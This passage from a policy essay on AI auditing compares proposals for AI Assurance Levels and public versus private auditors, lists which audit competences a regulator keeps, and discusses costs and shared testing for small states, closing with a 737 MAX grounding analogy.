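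Brundage and colleagues are more willing to give private auditors deep access, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise and agility. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors rely less on what the company tells them as the level rises. AAL-1, which they recommend as a baseline for advanced AI, matches the best current practice. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and a broader look at the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

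A regulator that buys an audit can use the audit's assurance level to decide what it still has to check. After an AAL-1 audit, it should use its legal powers to verify the company's most important claims. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. But that body's staff would need many of the same skills, because people who can't read a transcript will struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one.

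The two proposals differ most over tests that examine a model's insides. Private auditors may be better at these tests today, but Stein and colleagues point out that those with inside access learn the most and don't always share what they learn. A regulator that never runs such a test will gradually get worse at judging tests run by others, so it should probably take part in some of them even when a contractor leads.

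| Competence | What others can do | What the regulator has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and acceptable risk | Describe risks and estimate their size | The decision |
| Designing samples and keeping tests secret | Write most of the cases | The choice of sample and some cases that no contractor has seen |
| Reading transcripts | Read most of them | A random sample and the disputed cases |
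| Measuring the checker | Supply planted faults and run the trials | Some planted faults of its own |
| Replacing the checker | Maintain an unrelated one | The right and the ability to switch |
| Running tests on its own computers | Provide a secure shared facility | Control over what runs there |
| Securing records | Hold the fingerprints | The records and a way to verify them |
| Refusing approval | Give advice | The decision |

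Outsiders are better placed than the regulator to hold the records' fingerprints, because a regulator that held both the records and the only fingerprints could change both so that they still matched.

### Whether small states can afford it

All this may be too expensive for a small country. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people investigating a single threat. They scaled this estimate to a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024 and describe it as a rough first approximation. Few small states could hire that many specialists, even if they could match developers' salaries.

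Regulators can share much of the work, however. The international network of government AI institutes now has ten members and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI gives away much of its testing software, has agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. If each member maintained a different checker, every member would have a replacement available without paying for several.

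Sharing also has risks. If every country used the same checker, they would all miss the same faults, much as banks around the world did when they relied on the same credit ratings. A small state could have no control over the judge model, as happened to Kenya in the joint tests. The pool also depends on members that may lose their own access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that AISI's access to unreleased models is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill.

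A small state could reduce these risks by doing some of the work itself. It could plant 40 faults in its own languages to measure how many the shared checker finds, and have people read 300 random transcripts from local use, which would take about 25 hours. It would need a few capable specialists for this. For hiring and credit tools, it could rely mostly on ordinary statistics.

A regulator would also have to be willing to disagree with larger ones. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the aircraft's second crash. Singapore suspended 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA acted. Singapore didn't need to repeat the FAA's certification work to decide that the evidence no longer justified letting the aircraft fly.
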